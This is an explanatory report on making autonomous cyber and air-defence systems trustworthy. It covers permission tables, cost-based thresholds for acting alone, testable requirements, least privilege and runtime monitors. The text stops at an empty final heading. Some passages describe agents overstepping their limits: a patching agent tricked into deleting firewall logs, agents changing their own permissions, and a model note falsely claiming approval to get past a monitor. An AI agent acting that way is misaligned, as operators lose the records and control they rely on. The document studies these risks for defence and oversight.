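# Designing autonomous defensive systems to be trustworthy and transparent

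## What autonomous defensive systems do, and what trustworthy and transparent mean for them

Unlike an ordinary alarm, an autonomous defensive system both detects attacks and selects and carries out responses, without a person choosing each action. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's cybersecurity framework, which Malatji (2025) describes in *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework*, lists detecting and responding as separate functions, and in most organisations a person still decides how to respond to what is detected. The two kinds of autonomous defensive system are cyber defence agents and physical systems. A cyber defence agent is software that watches a computer network and acts on it, for example by isolating a machine or applying a patch. Physical systems track and intercept missiles, aircraft, drones and shells.

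Builders, buyers and regulators want an autonomous defensive system to be trustworthy, meaning that it does what people rely on it to do. They also want it to be transparent, meaning that the people concerned can find out what it did, why, and what it will do.

### Two systems at work

Microsoft's security product Defender has a function called automatic attack disruption, and Microsoft has published a timeline of its response to one incident at QNET, a direct-selling company. Sometime between 08:30 and 09:22, a user opened a malicious file. The file ran mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program that attackers often misuse, and fetched more code from a server the attacker controlled. That code ran at 09:23:20, and two detection engines raised alerts within the same second. By 09:25:02, the software had correlated the alerts, found malicious code on one machine with no sign of spread, and chosen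 to isolate that machine. At 09:25:28, the machine could exchange traffic only with Defender's management service.

The system took 128 seconds from the first alert to isolation, including 102 seconds to reach the decision, and no analyst took part. The isolation would end automatically, and analysts could lift it sooner. This is a vendor's account of its own success, and the 128 seconds exclude the time before the first alert. The user had opened the file at least a minute before that alert, and perhaps most of an hour before.

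The physical example, Phalanx, is much older. It is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends ships against missiles and aircraft that have got past their other defences. According to the U.S. Navy fact file *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx performs its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and "kill assessment", which means assessing whether it has destroyed the target. The Navy first installed it in 1980, aboard USS Coral Sea. It fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, so a full magazine lasts about 20 seconds. According to *Last line of defense*, by the manufacturer, RTX, the current version has control stations where operators can see and identify a target before the gun engages it.

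Both systems run through the same cycle.

| Step | Defender | Phalanx |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | Collects signals from devices, accounts, email and applications | Searches by radar, and in the current version also with an electro-optical sensor |
| Classify | Combines alerts into one incident and identifies the machines the attacker controls | Evaluates whether a detected object is a threat |
| Decide | Selects a response once confidence passes a threshold | Selects a target to engage |
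| Act | Blocks the machine's network traffic | Fires |
| Report | Logs the action and flags the incident for analysts | Assesses whether it destroyed the target |

If the system misclassifies something, it acts on the mistake. Treating a harmless event, machine or aircraft as an attack is a false positive. The harm depends heavily on the family of system, because an analyst can reconnect a laptop but gunfire is irreversible.

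### What makes the decision

The simplest decision-maker is a set of fixed rules, such as one that isolates a machine when certain alerts occur together. An assessor can read every rule, though the rules in a long list may interact in ways their writers missed. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on hardening networks by replaying attacks against them, calls such agents scripted because they execute predetermined sequences and do no reasoning while they run. It also describes planning agents, which work out a sequence from a model of the network's current state.

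Reinforcement learning replaces the rules with trial and error. At each step the agent observes the network, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is the function from observations to actions, so that the expected total reward rises. A defender's reward has to charge for two things at once. In outline:

reward = −(cost of machines the attacker reaches) − (cost of service the defence takes away)

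A defensive agent's behaviour depends on how heavily it is penalised for lost service relative to damage from attacks. If the penalty for lost service is too low, the best policy is to isolate everything, and if it is too high, the best policy is to do nothing. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both limiting attacks and maintaining service, using a virtual network with an automated attacker and simulated users. The reinforcement-learning agents defended more efficiently than a hand-written policy and came closest to the performance of human operators.

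Training such an agent on a live network is impractical because, as *Ask the Expert* (2026) points out, an untrained agent badly degrades service for normal users until it happens on reasonable behaviour. Developers therefore train it in simulation, and it must then work on a real network that differs from the simulated one. A trained policy is also harder to inspect than rules because it consists of numerical weights, none of which corresponds to a statement like "never isolate the mail server".

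The newest decision-making systems are agents built on large language models, which read logs and alerts as text and write a response plan. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) describes an agent whose model was fine-tuned on incident logs, each paired with a response plan and a written chain of reasoning. The model also predicts which alerts should follow from its plan, and it replans when the real alerts differ. A language model is harder to inspect than rules because, like a reinforcement learning policy, it consists of weights, and it has far more of them. It can explain its actions, but the explanation is also output and need not match what produced the action. *COHORT* is therefore too generous in presenting language models as a remedy for the opacity of reinforcement learning on the grounds that they can explain themselves.

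Products and prototypes often mix these kinds. In *Ask the Expert*, a language model gives advice only during training, and the developers discard it before deployment. Microsoft lists graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models among the parts of attack disruption, but the action taken at QNET was a standard isolation routine, the same one an analyst would trigger by hand. For an assessor, then, which steps of the cycle the learned parts control matters more than whether a product contains AI.

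### Why defence is harder to automate than most things

An autonomous defensive system senses, decides and acts without human approval, as a warehouse robot does, but it also faces opponents who study it in order to fool it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs American autonomous weapons, requires them to work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and it counts jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes attackers who deliberately generate signs of a high-confidence attack so that a network's automatic response shuts legitimate users out. Because an opponent picks the inputs, an error rate from last year's data is weaker evidence for these systems than a failure rate is for a pump or a brake.

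Defenders also have very little time. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says attackers using AI can do in minutes the reconnaissance and vulnerability discovery that once took weeks, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Air defence faces a similar problem in saturation attacks, in which more missiles or drones arrive at once than people can deal with one by one.

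To act in that time, the system needs powerful access in advance. Defender, for example, can disable a user's account through the servers that control logins for a whole organisation. Anyone who takes over an agent with such rights gains those rights too. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC counts every credential an AI agent can use as part of its "blast radius", the extent of the damage if the agent malfunctions or is compromised.

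Most machines have a safe state, usually "off", but autonomous defensive systems don't. A defence that switches itself off when in doubt lets the missile or the ransomware through. In its definition of failure, the U.S. Department of Defense says developers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, and may not do it "by never engaging targets". So every such system trades one harm against another, and somebody has to decide how much of one to accept to reduce the other.

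### Trust, transparency and the words for checking

Trust is an attitude people hold towards a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system itself, whether or not anyone trusts it. Surveys measure only trust, not how well the system behaves. Darktrace, a company that sells defensive AI, found that 92% of the security professionals it surveyed will not trust a defensive AI tool until they understand how it reaches its decisions. In the same survey, 89% said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs, yet 74% were limiting the AI's autonomy until explainability improves. Either many respondents are less sure of that visibility than they said, or it is not the kind they would need before letting a tool act.

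For the property itself, a list from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the Alan Turing Institute is a useful start. From interviews with experts inside and outside government, CSET drew six requirements for a trustworthy cyber defence system:

- adaptability, so that it keeps up with new threats;
- auditability, meaning logs of its decisions and their rationale;
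- directability, so that operators can redirect or terminate it;
- observability, meaning enough data for operators to follow the situation and the system's performance;
- security of the agents themselves against theft or compromise;
- transferability to real networks that do not exactly match the training environment.

Auditability and observability are matters of transparency, and different people need different information. An operator on watch needs to know, within seconds, what the system is doing and what it will do next. An investigator needs a full record afterwards, and a certifier needs design documents and test data. An employee whose laptop has just lost its connection mostly needs to know that a security tool disconnected it and whom to call. Defender shows analysts what it did through a yellow banner on the incident page, the current status of each affected machine and an entry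 in a log of actions.

An explanation is an account of why the system made a decision, and it is faithful if it states the actual causes of that decision. An unfaithful explanation can increase people's trust in the system without making the system more trustworthy.

The terms for checking a system are also easy to confuse. Verification checks, by proof, analysis or test, that the system meets its stated requirements. Validation checks that those requirements are right for the real use. Certification is an authority's formal statement that a given version of a system, in a given use, meets a standard. The authority may base it on an assurance case, which is a written argument, with supporting evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use.

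A system can meet its formal requirement and still behave wrongly. Microsoft states that Defender's containment actions have a precision of 99% or higher, meaning at most one action in a hundred is a false positive. Suppose a different product has that figure as its formal requirement. An assessor examines 1,000 isolations across all customers, finds eight mistakes and certifies the product. A hospital installs it, and a technician there uses a remote-administration tool on the server that sends laboratory results to the wards. The activity resembles an intrusion, so the agent isolates the server, and the wards go without results for an hour.

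The agent met its requirement, so verification succeeded, but validation failed because the requirement gave a laboratory server the same weight as a spare laptop. The requirement also did not count missed attacks, so an agent that acted only on the ten most blatant intrusions of the year could score 100%. A runtime monitor might have protected the hospital. It is a separate, simpler component that checks each proposed action while the system operates and blocks or replaces forbidden ones, such as isolating any machine on a protected list.

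The remaining terms describe the human's role. A human in the loop approves each action, a human on the loop watches and can intervene, and a human out of the loop does neither. The NCSC uses these terms for software agents, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

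The label depends on how a system is used as well as how it is engineered. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker, Anduril, markets it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that a person still made the final decision on each target. An operator "on the loop" may also have less control than the term suggests. Defender's customers can undo any automatic action, but at QNET nobody intervened during the critical 128 seconds. The Pentagon's definition of a supervised weapon is stricter, since operators must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which requires enough time to act as well as a stop button.

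### How far each family has spread by late 2026

Autonomous close-in air defence is routine. The US Navy uses Phalanx across its surface combatants, and the US Army uses it on land against rockets, artillery and mortar rounds. The Pentagon's directive exempts operator-supervised weapons of this kind from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, provided they are defending crewed ships or staffed bases against time-critical or saturation attacks. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities. It dates from January 2023 and may not last, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs the Pentagon to rewrite it, as Arms Control Today reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Drones are adding to the pressure for speed. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reported in November on a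 Pentagon memo meant to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons, autonomous or not.

In cyber defence, AI is much more common than autonomous action. In Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), 79% of security operations centres use AI tools, and 36% have built them into a defined workflow. In Darktrace's survey of more than 1,500 security leaders in 14 countries, 14% let AI take some remediation actions independently, 70% allowed action only with human approval, and 13% allowed only recommendations. Where autonomous action exists, it tends to be narrow. For example, Microsoft's automatic device isolation covers only workstations enrolled in its service, and the company's documentation still labels the function a preview.

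The learning agents described in the research papers are further from daily use. *COHORT* places reinforcement-learning defenders in simulated company networks, and language-model defenders in simulators, practice ranges and response-automation pipelines. Britain's planned Cyber Shield would require fully autonomous repair of vulnerabilities, which does not yet exist.

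## Deciding what the system may do without asking

It may be safe to let a cyber defence agent isolate a laptop but not a mail server. The owner therefore has to decide, before the system goes live, which actions it may take without asking. In its interim guidance of August 2026, the NCSC tells firms to assess first how much autonomy a system needs and what could go wrong, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The owner can record the decisions in a table of permitted actions. Most of the published advice concerns cyber defence, but the same method works for guns and missiles.

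### Drawing up the table

The builder starts by listing everything the system could do. CSET reprints 20 actions from OpenC2, a standard set of commands for security software, including scan, deny, contain, restart, delete and restore. Each row of the builder's list should name a target as well as an action, because the verbs alone are too broad. "Contain", for instance, could mean cutting off one laptop or a whole laboratory.

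The builder then rates each action on whether staff can undo it, how many machines or people it affects, and how long it can wait before the delay does harm. The NCSC's September 2026 post, *One does not simply defend agentically*, offers a similar framework. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) lists its five factors as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The list omits time, which often determines whether the system should ask first, since a person can review an action that can wait until Monday. Predictability is worth adding to the builder's three ratings, because a patch may break a program that nobody thought of, whereas quarantining a file has much the same effect every time.

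Each action then gets one of four permissions. Under "act alone", the system acts and logs what it did. Under "act and report", it also alerts a named person at once, who can reverse the action. Under "ask first", it proposes the action and waits. "Never" means that the system has no means of doing it at all. Part of the table for an invented hospital might look like this:

| Action | Can staff undo it? | Who or what it affects | How long it can wait | Permission |
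|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan a workstation for malicious code | Nothing to undo | One machine, which runs slower | Hours | Act alone |
| Quarantine a suspicious file | Yes, in seconds | One user | Minutes | Act alone |
| Isolate an office workstation | Yes, in a minute | One user | Minutes | Act and report |
| Isolate an eleventh workstation within an hour | Yes, but slowly | A department | Minutes | Ask first |
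| Isolate the laboratory-results server | The isolation, but not the delay to patients | Several wards | Minutes | Ask first |
| Patch the remote-access server | Usually | All staff working from home | Days | Ask first |
| Erase and rebuild a workstation | No | One user, and investigators who need the evidence | Hours | Ask first |
| Disconnect a patient monitor | The disconnection, but not the harm | A patient | Minutes | Never |
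| Act on a machine outside the hospital's network | Perhaps not | Strangers | Varies | Never |
| Change its own permissions or delete its own logs | Perhaps not | Everyone who relies on the system | Indefinitely | Never |

CSET notes that even human defenders rarely have full authority to act without approval, so a hospital can reasonably use its rules for a junior analyst on the night shift as a first draft. CSET's definition of autonomous cyber defence also excludes offensive action beyond the defended network, which supports one of the "never" rows.

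In the restricted rows, the owner should list forbidden effects as well as forbidden commands. An agent that may not isolate the laboratory server could get the same result by switching off the network equipment between the server and the wards, so the row should also forbid stopping results from reaching the wards. Any action missing from the table should count as "never" until someone adds it.

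The permissions also need enforcement and an owner. DIGIT reports that the NCSC's guidance warns developers who steer an agent with written instructions not to "rely on prompting alone" and recommends adding technical controls. The simplest control for a "never" row is to withhold the password or key that the action requires. For higher-risk uses, the guidance also calls for named people or groups to be responsible for what the agent does, and the table is a natural place for their names.

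A permissions table for a ship's air defences would have rows for tracking an object, warning it by radio, jamming it and firing at it. The right permissions would differ between peace and war. CSET suggests that an agent's authority could vary with the threat, much as American forces move between DEFCON alert levels. The table would then have one column for each alert level. A person should switch between columns, because an attacker who could trigger the switch would control how freely the system acts.

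An outside assessor can check a running system against its table without understanding the model inside. The assessor takes a month of actions from the network's own records, looks up each one in the table, and counts those that have no row or exceeded their permission. The count should be zero. For the "never" rows, the assessor can log in with the agent's credentials on a test copy of the network and try each action.

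### A threshold for acting alone

The ratings help to sort the clear cases, but the isolation of a workstation or a server also depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose an alert arrives and the agent can either act now or wait for a person. Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let C be the cost of acting when there is no attack, and L the extra loss from waiting when there is one. Then:

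expected cost of acting now = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of waiting = p × L

If the attack is real, the person would order the same action a little later, so the cost of the action itself is the same either way and drops out. Acting now is cheaper when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which gives the rule:

act alone when p > C / (C + L)

In these two invented examples, one unit of harm equals an hour of one employee's work. In the first, wrongly isolating a workstation loses its user two hours, so C = 2. Waiting lets the attacker spread to other machines, so L = 50. The threshold is 2/52, or about 4%. In the second, wrongly isolating a hospital server does 500 units of harm and waiting still does 50, so the threshold is 500/550, or about 91%.

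An agent that isolates workstations at a 4% probability will usually be wrong, but it loses less time than one that waits. Over 100 alerts at exactly that probability, isolating every machine wastes 96 × 2 = 192 hours, while waiting loses 4 × 50 = 200. For the server, even 80% is too low, because over 100 such alerts acting loses 20 × 500 = 10,000 hours and waiting loses 80 × 50 = 4,000. A buyer who demands 99% certainty before every action is therefore too strict for most workstations, though about right for a machine whose C is a hundred times its L.

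C and L can be changed, often more easily than the detector can be improved. If the agent blocks only remote-administration traffic to the hospital server and lets laboratory results through, C might fall from 500 to 20, which would lower the threshold to 20/70, or about 29%. A well-staffed night shift raises the threshold because it reduces L. If an analyst answers within a minute and L for the workstation drops to 1, the agent should wait unless p exceeds 67%.

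CSET describes other ways to reduce L. Defenders can slow the network down during an attack, or switch to fully manual operation, so that people can keep up. Some attacks leave time anyway, because large files take a while to copy and some intruders move slowly to avoid detection. But *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a policy paper, points to cases where safe operation depends on acting before a person can decide, so L is large however good the staff are.

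### Where the formula falls short

The formula uses the probability of an attack, but a detector's score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean a 95% chance of one. An assessor can check by counting how many past alerts with scores near 0.95 were real. If only 85% were, the agent would isolate the hospital server at an expected cost of 75, even though the expected cost of waiting was 42.5. Measuring a rate near 90% to within three percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes nearly 400 investigated alerts. A large company may collect that many for its workstations in a few months, but a hospital may never have that many for its laboratory server. The probabilities are therefore hardest to check on the machines where errors do the most harm.

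The formula also assumes that nobody triggers alerts deliberately. A low threshold helps the attackers Enriquez describes, who provoke false positives on purpose, because they need only push the estimated probability above 4% to get a workstation isolated. The harm also doesn't simply add up across workstations. Isolating one loses two hours of work, but isolating 300 in an admissions office stops admissions. This is why the eleventh isolation within an hour has a separate row.

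Some harms cannot be measured in hours or money. Setting C at 500 for the hospital server puts a late blood result on the same scale as an office worker's lost morning, and someone has to decide how to weigh one against the other. The problem is worse in air defence. If a mistaken shot would kill 200 airline passengers and a missile that gets through would kill 200 sailors, then C equals L, and the formula allows the gun to fire at anything more likely than not to be a missile.

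Few people would accept that rule, because killing civilians by mistake is a different wrong from failing to stop an attack. Making C a thousand times L raises the threshold to 99.9%, but a realistic test programme could hardly show that a detector is that accurate. It is better to put such cases under "ask first" or "never" before calculating any threshold, for example by requiring approval to fire at anything that flies like an airliner.

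Owners are also likely to count only their own losses in C. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* warns that automatic blocking, rerouting or deception can have effects across borders, where the people affected had no say in the threshold. And the formula assumes that the person asked gives the right answer. If that person sometimes dismisses real attacks, the loss from waiting is greater than L, and the threshold should be lower.

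Despite these faults, the calculation is worth doing for the middle rows of the table, where actions are reversible and affect few people. It requires the owner to write down two numbers that other people can dispute. If halving or doubling either number doesn't change the permission, the owner can stop arguing about that number.

### Turning principles into requirements

The table sets out what the system may do, but the owner also needs requirements for how the system as a whole must behave. Published principles, such as CSET's six, are usually too vague to test. CSET's principles draw on 23 interviews with specialists, from a study that collected data between November 2022 and January 2023. CSET found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use at the time, so the principles reflect what experts expected to need rather than lessons from failures. CSET itself called for policy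 guidance to set initial targets that match the risk of the decisions an agent may make.

A testable requirement has a number, and a test that the system could fail. Here are three of the six rewritten in that form, with invented numbers:

| Principle | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Directability: operators can redirect or terminate the system | Within 10 seconds of an operator's stop command, the agent starts no new action and abandons any unfinished one | 60 unannounced stop commands at random moments, some while the agent's software is frozen or the network congested; all 60 must succeed |
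| Auditability: the system logs its decisions and their rationale | The log contains every action, with its time, its target, the alerts behind it and the row of the table that permitted it | Compare 30 days of the log with records kept by the network equipment; no action may be missing |
| Adaptability: the system keeps up with new threats | The agent contains at least 80% of attacks that use techniques published after its training ended, within five minutes of the first alert, and isolates no more than 1% of healthy machines | Outside testers run 50 such attacks on a copy of the network amid normal traffic, without telling the developer which |

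The ten-second limit for directability is based on how fast the controlled system acts. In the QNET incident, Defender finished isolating the machine 26 seconds after deciding to do so, so a stop command that took a minute would have arrived too late. If the stop command works in 60 consecutive trials, that shows with 95% confidence that it fails less than 5% of the time. Showing that it fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 consecutive successes.

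To test auditability, the assessor has to compare the agent's log with records that the agent cannot write to. Otherwise, an agent that failed to log an action would pass, because the assessor would have no other record of the action. The test shows whether the log is complete, but not whether the agent acted for the reasons it logged.

The adaptability requirement has two parts because an agent could contain every new attack by isolating every machine. An agent that contains 40 of the 50 attacks meets the 80% target, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. A buyer who needs to be confident that the true rate is at least 80% has to run more attacks or set a higher pass mark.

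People may disagree about which numbers to choose. CSET's interviewees expected that testing would have to satisfy stakeholders with competing interests and values. In a hospital, the security team will want a high containment rate and ward staff will want few isolations. Both should sign the requirement before anyone sees the results.

### Who wants more autonomy, and who wants less

In the NCSC's September post, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, gives reasons for caution. Chismon argues that an attacker's problems are mostly technical and come with a clear signal of success, such as an exploit working or malware contacting its controller. Automated tools do well with such signals. Defensive work often has no clear sign of success, and it takes place on live systems, where a bad patch can take down remote access for the whole company. According to Martin,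 Chismon concludes that a person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it.

An attacker loses almost nothing when an exploit fails, so C and the threshold in the formula are both close to zero, and the attacker can let an AI agent try nearly anything. A defender's C is seldom so low. Chismon's conclusion is too broad, though, if it covers every defensive action. It fits the laboratory server well but the quarantined file poorly, and the NCSC's own five factors are meant to distinguish such cases.

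Chismon, borrowing from the security researcher Halvar Flake, also describes defensive problems as political. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) explains that for a small firm this means finding the money to replace an old server, agreeing a time for patching, or getting approval for a firewall change that might break something. An AI product removes none of these obstacles. Drawing up the table is also political, because the head of the laboratory has to agree to a value for C and accept that the agent will sometimes be wrong. Without that agreement, even an agent with excellent detection will spend its time waiting for approval.

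The post recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for analysts. *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* (Woollacott, 2026) adds penetration testing (attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses) before an application goes live, when a mistake does little harm to the business. Heaton suggests beginning where the tool only advises a person, on a limited set of systems, with an easy way to undo mistakes. An earlier NCSC post, which New Business reprinted, recommends tightly bounded pilots that expand as confidence grows. For the table, this means starting most rows at "ask first" and loosening them as evidence comes in.

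The same agency is also planning for much more autonomy. Computer Weekly reported that its Cyber Shield would pair "red" agents that look for weaknesses with "blue" agents that defend against them, and that the agents might not need human intervention. The Record reported that the organisations that own the systems would keep control of the agents. This plan is compatible with Chismon's position, which was about the present. Chismon accepts that making autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem, and the NCSC intends to publish a research agenda on it.

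Research prototypes are built with the same caution. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems built on large language models and graded each system's autonomy from Level 0 to Level 3. Level 0 systems only make recommendations, Level 1 systems act as copilots for a human operator, Level 2 systems need approval at critical points, and Level 3 systems work from start to finish with little or no human involvement.

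| Measure | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Can execute at least some actions (Levels 1 to 3) | 100% | 85.7% |
| Keep a human approval step (Levels 0 to 2) | 17.0% | 85.7% |
| Fully autonomous (Level 3) | 83.0% | 14.3% |

It is a coincidence that 85.7% appears twice. Five of the 35 defensive systems are at Level 0 and five are at Level 3, so removing either group leaves 30. The first row understates the gap between offence and defence because it counts copilots as able to execute actions. If only Levels 2 and 3 count, the shares are 94% for offence and 43% for defence.

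Shahriar and colleagues attribute the difference partly to developers deliberately limiting what defensive agents can do, since quarantining a machine or cutting its connection can have serious consequences. That is plausible, but the setting also matters. Offensive agents often run in sandboxes, closed test environments where mistakes harm nobody, and a defensive agent could have full autonomy there just as safely. The survey counts designs in research papers, so we can't infer from it how much authority companies give the agents they run.

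In physical defence, the Pentagon is pushing for faster decisions. In the counter-drone memo of 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction". They must report each case to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's work against drones. Vincent reports that Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. Legal reviews continue under the memo, and it does not authorise weapons to fire without human approval, which is covered by the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

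In effect, the memo requires officials to write down L. This corrects a bias, because a mistaken engagement leads to an investigation while a slow approval often goes unrecorded. Chismon observes the opposite pressure in companies, where a botched defensive action and an attack may do the same damage but "the board can't shout at an attacker over the phone". An organisation that records only mistaken actions will restrict its system too much, and recording only delays has the opposite effect.

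The owner of a table should therefore keep, for every row, a list of the actions that staff reversed, with the harm each caused, and a list of the requests that waited for approval, with what the attacker did in the meantime. If the hospital's agent asks to isolate the laboratory server 20 times in a year, and staff refuse 15 times because nothing was wrong, "ask first" was the right permission. If they approve all 20 requests and the attacker reached other machines during several of the waits, the owner has reason to let the agent take a milder action without asking, such as blocking remote administration.

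## Limiting the system's actions so that its behaviour can be proved

A learned component is a poor choice for enforcing a table of permitted actions because nobody can read its rules from its weights. Engineers therefore put a runtime monitor, or gate, between the learned component and the network, and prove properties of the gate instead of the learned component. The learned component can propose any action, but only actions that pass the gate take effect.

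A property that holds for every possible proposal also holds for foolish proposals and ones planted by an attacker, and it still holds after the vendor replaces the model. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) gives a practical reason for working on the interface between an agent and the systems it acts on: military buyers get their models as finished components, updated on the vendor's schedule, and cannot retrain them.

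The gate can only check a precise proposal. *PocketAgents* (2026), which describes a library of defence agents built on language models, gives the example "block the suspicious host". Before acting on this, the software has to turn it into a specific action, target and scope, such as dropping remote-administration traffic from one named laptop for 30 minutes.

Most of the evidence for this approach comes from aircraft, robots and simulated worlds. One study below, C-MADF, is about cyber defence, and none is about air defence.

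### Least privilege and separate compartments

Least privilege means giving each component only the access that its task requires. It is the main theme of *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. In one of its scenarios, an organisation gives a patching agent write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs, because its permissions allow both. If its account had been unable to write to the logs, the deletion would have failed however the model interpreted the request.

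Several of the guidance's controls suit a defence agent:

- The agent receives credentials for high-impact actions only when it needs them, and they expire when the job is done.
- A central service checks the agent's authorisation at every request, because an attacker can exploit an "allow" decision left over from start-up.
- The agent cannot change its own privileges.
- The agent runs in an enclave with no write access to logs.

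An agent that relies on temporary credentials cannot act if an intruder has disabled the server that issues them. An owner could let the agent keep permanent credentials for quarantining files and isolating workstations, and make it request temporary ones for other actions.

ASD's ACSC and its partners also tell organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would rule out much of what cyber defence agents are meant to do. However, it is mainly about agents built on language models, so it applies less to a product that triggers a fixed isolation routine.

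Least privilege fails if a component can break out of its compartment. The best-known test of such compartments is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the programme began by giving a red team of professional hackers six weeks with each vehicle, its documents and its source code. The team connected to a small quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control. DARPA's own case study, *HACMS*, reports that the team also reached the flight-control computer on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots.

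The researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in forms that let them prove properties of it. The next phase is more relevant to defence agents because the team deliberately left part of the software unverified. They divided the mission computer into two partitions using seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) that controls what each program can access. One partition held the verified code, including all communication with the ground. The other ran Linux and an unverified camera application.

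The red team then received full administrator rights inside the Linux partition. In six weeks it could not break out of the partition or disrupt the flight. In one attack on the quadcopter in flight, it destroyed the camera application, but every flight-critical function kept working. DARPA says the team later repeated the attack on the Little Bird in flight, with two test pilots at the controls.

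Nobody proves everything because proofs take so much work. Fisher and colleagues put seL4 at about 10,000 lines of code and its proof at 480,000. Design and implementation took two person-years and the proof took another eleven, not counting nine spent on tools. They recommend verifying the parts that can confine the rest, and advise "Don't verify all code".

DARPA, which funded the work, says that nobody has successfully hacked the system, but the trials excluded physical access and assumed that the hardware was correct. Unlike a camera, a defence agent has a legitimate route out of its compartment, because its job is to isolate machines. Separation cannot stop the agent from isolating machines it shouldn't, so something has to check its actions. HACMS added such a check in its last phase, using a verified monitor that overrides all other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area.

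### A monitor with a simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture extends this idea. An untrusted, high-performance controller runs the system until a monitor detects danger, and then a simple, trusted controller takes over. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system to balance a rod upright at the end of a motor-driven rotating arm. The untrusted controller was a neural network with 769 parameters.

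Four numbers, two angles and two speeds, describe the rod's state, x. From some of these states the trusted controller can bring the rod back upright, and from others it cannot. Nesti and colleagues approximated the recoverable states with an ellipsoid:

xᵀPx < 1

Here the matrix P is chosen to make the ellipsoid as large as possible within the recoverable region. The left-hand side is 0 when the rod is perfectly balanced and reaches 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. The monitor computes this value every two milliseconds. When it reaches 1, the trusted controller takes over, and it returns control to the network only when the value has fallen below 0.1, to avoid switching rapidly back and forth. The monitor also checks that the network's answers arrive on time. In a demonstration, someone pushed the rod, the network drove it towards falling, and the trusted controller recovered it.

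This argument does not depend on what the network has learned, but Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that one bad command could move the rod from inside the ellipsoid to an unrecoverable state before the next check. Preventing this requires the monitor to predict the next state. They left that out because time was short, the ellipsoid lay well inside the recoverable region, and the problem never arose in their experiments. That is a reasonable judgement for a rod on a bench, but it means the guarantee depends partly on testing.

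A cautious boundary also reduces performance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the untrusted controller gets only as much freedom as the certified region allows. If that region is much smaller than the actual safe region, the monitor intervenes needlessly. Their method adjusts the certified region to the circumstances, and it kept a mobile robot safe while they injected faults.

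The difficulty for cyber defence is finding the trusted controller, because a network under attack, unlike a rod, has no obvious safe state. A builder can write a short list of fallback rules: keep existing blocks in place, cut only remote administration from the suspect machine, and call an analyst. But no equation describes the states from which those rules can save the network, and if the intruder already controls the login servers, they probably can't. Simplex therefore provides a sensible fallback for cyber defence, but without the mathematical guarantee. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which puts a similar gate in front of changes that agents propose to cloud systems, makes the same distinction. The gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but the judgement about whether a change makes sense remains probabilistic.

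A monitor for a language-model agent also needs facts that the model cannot supply. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes an incident-response agent with six guarded operations, including validating an approval, destructive repair and reporting outside the organisation. The model selects one of the enabled actions and may add a note, but the monitor never receives the note, so writing "the duty manager approved this" cannot affect the monitor's decisions. The paper includes only four runs of the model, presented as illustrations, so it does not show how often the monitor would stop harmful actions.

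### Removing forbidden actions before the choice

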